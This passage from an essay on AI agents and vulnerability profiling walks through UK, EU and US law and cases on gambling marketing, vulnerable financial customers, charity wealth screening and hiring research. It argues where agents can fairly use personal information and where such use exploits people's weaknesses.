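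Criminal law required much more. Epsilon's employees knew that some of their clients had been arrested or convicted and kept selling to them. At Macromark, according to U.S. Department of Justice charges, an executive sent a client a newspaper article about mail fraud against older people, along with material linking the client's own letters to it. An agent will seldom see evidence this clear, but it can ask to see the letter the marketer plans to send. That would have been enough to expose both the prize draws and the astrologers.

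### A betting company and a problem gambler

Between 2017 and 2019, a British man known in court as RTM lost large sums with Sky Betting and Gaming, an online betting company. The company had processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. He later sued, arguing that he was an addict and that the marketing had made him gamble and lose more.

Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes models revealed in evidence. One predicted which customers who bet before a match would also bet during it, so that the marketing team could encourage them. Another flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them. High activity may mean that someone is rich and fond of football, but it is also what one would expect of an addict, so a model built to find the best customers would pick out both.

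RTM had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but in January 2025 the High Court ruled that his consent didn't count because his addiction had compromised his ability to choose. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). It held that consent depends on what a person does, such as ticking a box, and on whether the arrangements for consenting are fair and clear, and that a company doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind. It also found that the first judge was wrong to treat the company's profiling for marketing as necessarily unlawful.

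There is a good argument for this. Companies can't see into their customers' minds, and if a later finding of addiction could cancel consent given by ticking a box, no company could rely on that consent. But the judges left open a challenge based on fairness. According to Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), Lord Justice Warby remarked that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised the person's ability to choose. The remark doesn't bind later courts. RTM's own unfairness claim remains undecided, and on 28 September 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal on part of his case (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026).

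A customer who ticks a box for marketing has agreed to receive offers, but not to let an agent work out that he cannot stop betting and time the offers accordingly. A betting company might argue that the four questions no longer protect someone like RTM because he agreed, but the answer to the question about agreement is still no.

The company can use the same flag to help him. Britain's Gambling Commission requires operators to watch for signs of harm and to stop marketing and new bonuses for customers who show strong ones. An agent working for an operator can therefore look for signs of compulsive gambling and report them to the team that intervenes. If the marketing team asks for a list of the most active customers, the agent should remove everyone who shows signs of harm before handing it over.

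### Vulnerable customers in finance

Financial firms in Britain have to look for vulnerable people too. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) groups the causes under health, life events, resilience and capability. Its examples include bereavement, too much debt, addiction, low emotional resilience and having nobody to turn to.

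By this definition, Denise Harrow has at least one characteristic of vulnerability and perhaps several, although the European Commission doesn't read the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability as covering loneliness. The FCA can use a wide definition because it asks firms to take care with the people included, and including them doesn't expose firms to the AI Act's fines. Its surveys found such characteristics in 46% of British adults in February 2020 and 53% that October, during the pandemic. The FCA regards these characteristics as signs of increased risk, and a firm that turned away everyone with one would be refusing about half of British adults.

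The FCA wants staff to spot signs of vulnerability and firms to keep information about a customer's needs where staff can find it. A marketer could take this as permission for the bookkeeper's profile, since he would have to know she was grieving to treat her well.

He is right that the finding may be the same. If she were already the firm's client, an agent could properly record that she was recently bereaved, that staff should write before calling, and that she might like more time or a friend at meetings. This use serves her because it makes it easier for her to decide. The susceptibility profile uses the same bereavement to recommend whatever is most likely to make her agree.

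But she isn't a client, and the guidance is about customers and the people a product is meant for. It asks firms to make it easy for customers to say what they need. An adviser can do that by asking her at a first meeting whether anything would make the process easier. He can also learn from general research that people who have just sold a home after a death often want to postpone big decisions, and design his service around that without knowing which of his prospects are widows.

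Data protection law allows firms to record such needs. The FCA and ICO (2026) said jointly in March that it doesn't stop firms that comply with it from achieving good outcomes for consumers. The greater danger is that a note meant to protect a client ends up with the sales team. If an agent can search all of a firm's records, a salesperson could ask it for every client whose spouse died this year and get a list that a fraudster would pay for. The firm can prevent this by letting only the staff who look after clients read notes about vulnerability, and an agent with access to those notes should not use them in a sales task.

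Removing vulnerable people from a sales list can also reveal who they are, because the marketer can compare the shortened list with the original. It is safer if a client-care team removes the names and sends the letters itself, or if the agent removes them together with other groups, such as people who have moved or objected to marketing, without saying who belongs to which group.

Leaving vulnerable people out can also harm them. A widow who never hears about a better savings account may lose more than she would from a mildly pushy letter. For an ordinary product, sending everyone the same plain letter is therefore often better than excluding vulnerable people.

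The ICO and FCA's *Jointly Prepared Statement* (2025) discusses "targeted support", under which the regulators now allow an authorised firm to make a suggestion to someone because she belongs to a group of consumers with shared characteristics. For example, a pension company might write to customers who are drawing their savings too fast and suggest a lower rate. So using a segment to approach a named person isn't wrong in itself. The pension company is acting on a financial need that its product can meet and that the customer would be glad to have pointed out, neither of which would be true of a segment defined by loneliness.

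### Preparing for a sales meeting

A salesperson about to meet a purchasing manager can reasonably expect a briefing on the manager's job, her company's recent orders, the suppliers it has complained about and the talk she gave at a trade fair. Purchasing managers expect visitors to have read such things, and she may be annoyed if they haven't.

Suppose the agent also finds that the prospect's father died last week. The salesperson would want to know, at least so that he doesn't joke about families. The agent can serve both of them by suggesting that he offer her the option of a later date. It doesn't have to tell him why, and the offer is right even if he never finds out. It should not suggest that he open with condolences on the grounds that grieving people warm to those who notice.

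Negotiations are harder, because each side wants to know how badly the other needs the deal. A company's published accounts may show that it is short of cash. Buyers and suppliers have always read such accounts, and a company cannot be lonely or frightened. But the debts of a one-woman business are the owner's own. The agent can report an unpaid court judgment against her to a supplier deciding whether to give her 60 days to pay, because it bears on her ability to pay. The agent should leave the judgment out if a customer wants to know how far he can push down her price, because it would only show him how desperate she is.

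Refusing to profile people's psychological vulnerabilities still allows ordinary bargaining, though a tough negotiator may disagree. He can still use, for example, competing quotes, the size of his order and his freedom to walk away.

### Donors and wealth screening

In December 2016 and April 2017, Britain's ICO fined thirteen charities a total of £181,000 for practices that included secretly screening donors' wealth, even though they were raising money for good causes. They included well-known charities such as Oxfam, the NSPCC and Cancer Research UK, and the largest fine, £25,000, went to the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. Some had hired companies to examine millions of supporters' incomes, property values, lifestyles and circles of friends so that fundraisers could ask the richest for more. Others had tracked down telephone numbers or addresses that supporters had chosen not to give,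 or had swapped donor lists.

The fines could have been much higher, but Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, reduced them to avoid adding to donors' distress.

The four questions would not have ruled out the screening, because being rich is not a weakness. The screening broke the law because donors did not know about it. Charities objected that wealth research spares poorer supporters from requests they can't afford and saves money for the cause. Both points are fair, but neither justifies secrecy. If a charity plainly tells its supporters that it looks up their wealth and lets them refuse, it can still have an agent read company registers and lists of past donors. Before starting, the agent can ask whether the charity has done this.

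A charity that asks which supporters might leave it something in their wills comes closer to requesting a susceptibility profile. A long record of gifts and a stated wish to be remembered are relevant, but a recent diagnosis or having no visitors is not. Suppose the death notice for the bookkeeper's husband had asked for donations to a hospice instead of flowers. The hospice could thank her and tell her how it had used the money, because she chose that connection. It should not give her name to an agent that picks out new widows for a campaign about wills.

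A generous person can look vulnerable to others. Olive Cooke, who had sold poppies for veterans in Bristol for most of her life, died in 2015 at the age of 92. A fundraising watchdog found that 99 charities had held her details and estimated that they had sent her 466 letters in a single year. Her family said the charities were not to blame for her death. She may well have liked giving, and any one charity would have seen only a loyal supporter who received a few letters.

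An agent that ranks supporters by past gifts will put people like her at the top of every list, along with people who give because they can't bear to refuse. It can't reliably tell the two groups apart and shouldn't try to by reading their posts. The charity can protect both groups by limiting how often it writes to anyone, however generous, and by not selling or swapping their names. Epsilon's fraudulent clients had found some of their victims through charities' records.

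### Finding candidates for a job

Finding a bookkeeper for a recruiter's client is the easiest commercial request to satisfy. An agent can search for people with payroll certificates and long experience, read what they have published about their work, and note what they say they want from a job. Recruiters of engineers and scientists can learn more from a candidate's code or papers than from anything she has written about her life outside work.

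The recruiter also asked which offer would be most likely to persuade Denise Harrow. The agent can report what bookkeepers earn in the area, how long her commute would be and whether his client offers flexible hours. It should leave out her remark that the house was too expensive on one wage. A generous employer might offer her more because of it, but a mean one would realise that she can't hold out for long and offer her little. The recruiter does better by stating a fair salary at the start, which works whether or not she needs the money.

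Some recruiters ask what would push a person out of her job. Suppose she works for a wholesaler whose published accounts show three years of losses. The recruiter can point this out, since she can check and weigh it. But if he waits until she has fallen behind on her mortgage and then tells her that her employer may not last the winter, he is using her fear to rush her. An AI agent can supply the accounts, but it should not help him time his approach to her money troubles.

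Candidates' health and family plans are an easy case, because discrimination laws in Europe and the United States restrict how employers may use them. If an employer learns from an agent that a candidate is trying for a baby and then rejects her, it will find it hard to prove that this played no part. If the job involves travel, the recruiter can state how much and let candidates decide for themselves.

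### Whether social media screening predicts performance

A 2016 study by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues casts doubt on the argument that reading candidates' posts helps employers find out who will do the job well. Recruiters looked at the Facebook pages of 416 students who were applying for jobs and rated how suitable each would be. About a year later, the researchers asked supervisors to rate the job performance of the students they could trace. The recruiters' ratings had correlations of −.13 to −.04 with the supervisors' ratings, so they didn't help identify who would perform well. They also didn't predict who would leave, and they tended to favour women and white applicants.

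A smaller 2012 study by Donald Kluemper and colleagues was more encouraging. Trained raters judged students' personalities from Facebook, and their judgements were related to job performance among the few dozen students whose supervisors took part. With so few people, the result could easily be a fluke, but structured personality ratings might work better than a recruiter's general impression. A later project by several members of Van Iddekinge's team gave recruiters more structure, but their ratings still did not predict performance.

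These researchers studied people reading Facebook pages, and a language model may infer more from the same text. But it would still have to predict job performance better than methods that candidates know about. In a widely used 2022 review, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation with job performance at .42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, and .33 for work sample tests. For example, a wholesaler that wants to know whether a bookkeeper is careful can give her a month of muddled accounts to put in order.

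Screening also shows employers things they would be better off not knowing. Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong sent applications from invented candidates to more than 4,000 American employers and created matching social media profiles that alone revealed each candidate's religion. In the most strongly Republican areas, the Muslim candidate got fewer interview invitations than the Christian one. Only a minority of employers seem to have searched for the candidates. If every recruiter has an agent that searches routinely, more recruiters will learn such facts unless the agent leaves them out of its report.

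### Hiring law in the EU

The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it is intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates. The supplier has to manage risks, test the data and keep records. The employer has to tell candidates that it is using the system and put a competent person in charge of overseeing it. Some tools that only do minor preparatory work are exempt from these duties, but never if they profile people.

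Under the EU AI Act, anyone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties, including the paperwork. A recruiter might do this without noticing by asking a general research agent to rank five bookkeepers. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

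The Act's ban on inferring people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates but limit it to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. An employer therefore can't use software that scores how nervous a candidate looks in a video interview, but the ban doesn't stop an agent from reading a candidate's posts and concluding that she is unhappy. Reading posts is probably less reliable than scoring the video when the posts are few and old, and the candidate is less likely to know about it.

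### Consumer reports and lawsuits in the United States

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports on a job candidate's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living if a company compiles them for others to use in hiring. An employer must tell the candidate and get her written permission before obtaining such a report, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can dispute errors with the company that compiled the report.

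The Federal Trade Commission applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to online profiles in 2012. Spokeo, which merged information from social networks and other sources, had marketed its profiles to recruiters without following the act. It paid $800,000 to settle.

A lawsuit filed in California in January 2026 raises the same issue for AI. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who had applied for jobs through Eightfold's recruitment software, allege that the company compiled hidden reports on applicants and scored their likelihood of success from zero to five. They say they had no chance to see or correct the reports. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. If such a score counts as a consumer report, a company that supplies an AI recruitment agent could owe every candidate a copy of what the agent wrote about them.

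Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its hiring software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He says employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2025, a federal judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 has a large gap because it regulates companies that compile reports for others, and an employer that does its own research generally falls outside it. The gap mattered little when this research took a manager an hour per candidate. Now an employer can use an AI agent instead of a broker to produce the sort of report that Spokeo sold. Whether the agent's supplier then counts as the compiler is unsettled.

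Employers have their best case for looking into a weakness when a job involves money. A bookkeeper can pay invoices, and one who is deep in debt has a motive to steal. Many employers check credit records for this reason. In a 2012 study, Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues found that employees with better credit scores received better performance ratings, but the scores did not predict misconduct, employers' main fear. One study is not conclusive, and some regulators of financial firms expect such checks anyway.

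An agent can accept that debt is relevant and still leave out its own guess about whether a candidate is in debt, because the employer can find out more reliably and fairly. Once it has decided to offer her the job, it can ask her permission to run a formal check. She then knows about the check and can explain that the debt came from her husband's illness, or correct the record if the debt belongs to someone with the same name. The employer can also require a second signature on large payments, which also protects it from theft by employees who have no debts.

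### Spies and extremist recruiters

Some recruiters select people because of their weaknesses. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence. He had set up a fake consulting firm that received more than 400 CVs, mostly from American military and government staff, and he approached other people through a professional networking site. His handlers wanted to know whether a target was unhappy at work, had money troubles or had children to support. He then paid targets to write reports, which they believed were for clients in Asia.

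A commercial headhunter might want to know all of these things about a candidate, and an agent couldn't tell from the wording of a request which of the two was asking. It doesn't have to if it keeps money troubles and family pressures out of every recruitment report. Yeo could still have saved time by using an agent just to find people with the right experience. An agent should therefore be more careful with a request for people who hold security clearances, especially if the requester can't name the client or the job.

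Extremist groups often look for people who are isolated, humiliated or angry about an injustice. If someone asks the agent to find such people for a cause, no part of the request is legitimate, and the agent should refuse all of it. A youth worker may ask about the same signs because she is worried about a boy she knows. The agent can help her without searching for his accounts. It can explain in general terms how such groups win people's trust, suggest how to keep talking to him, and direct her to a service that works with families.
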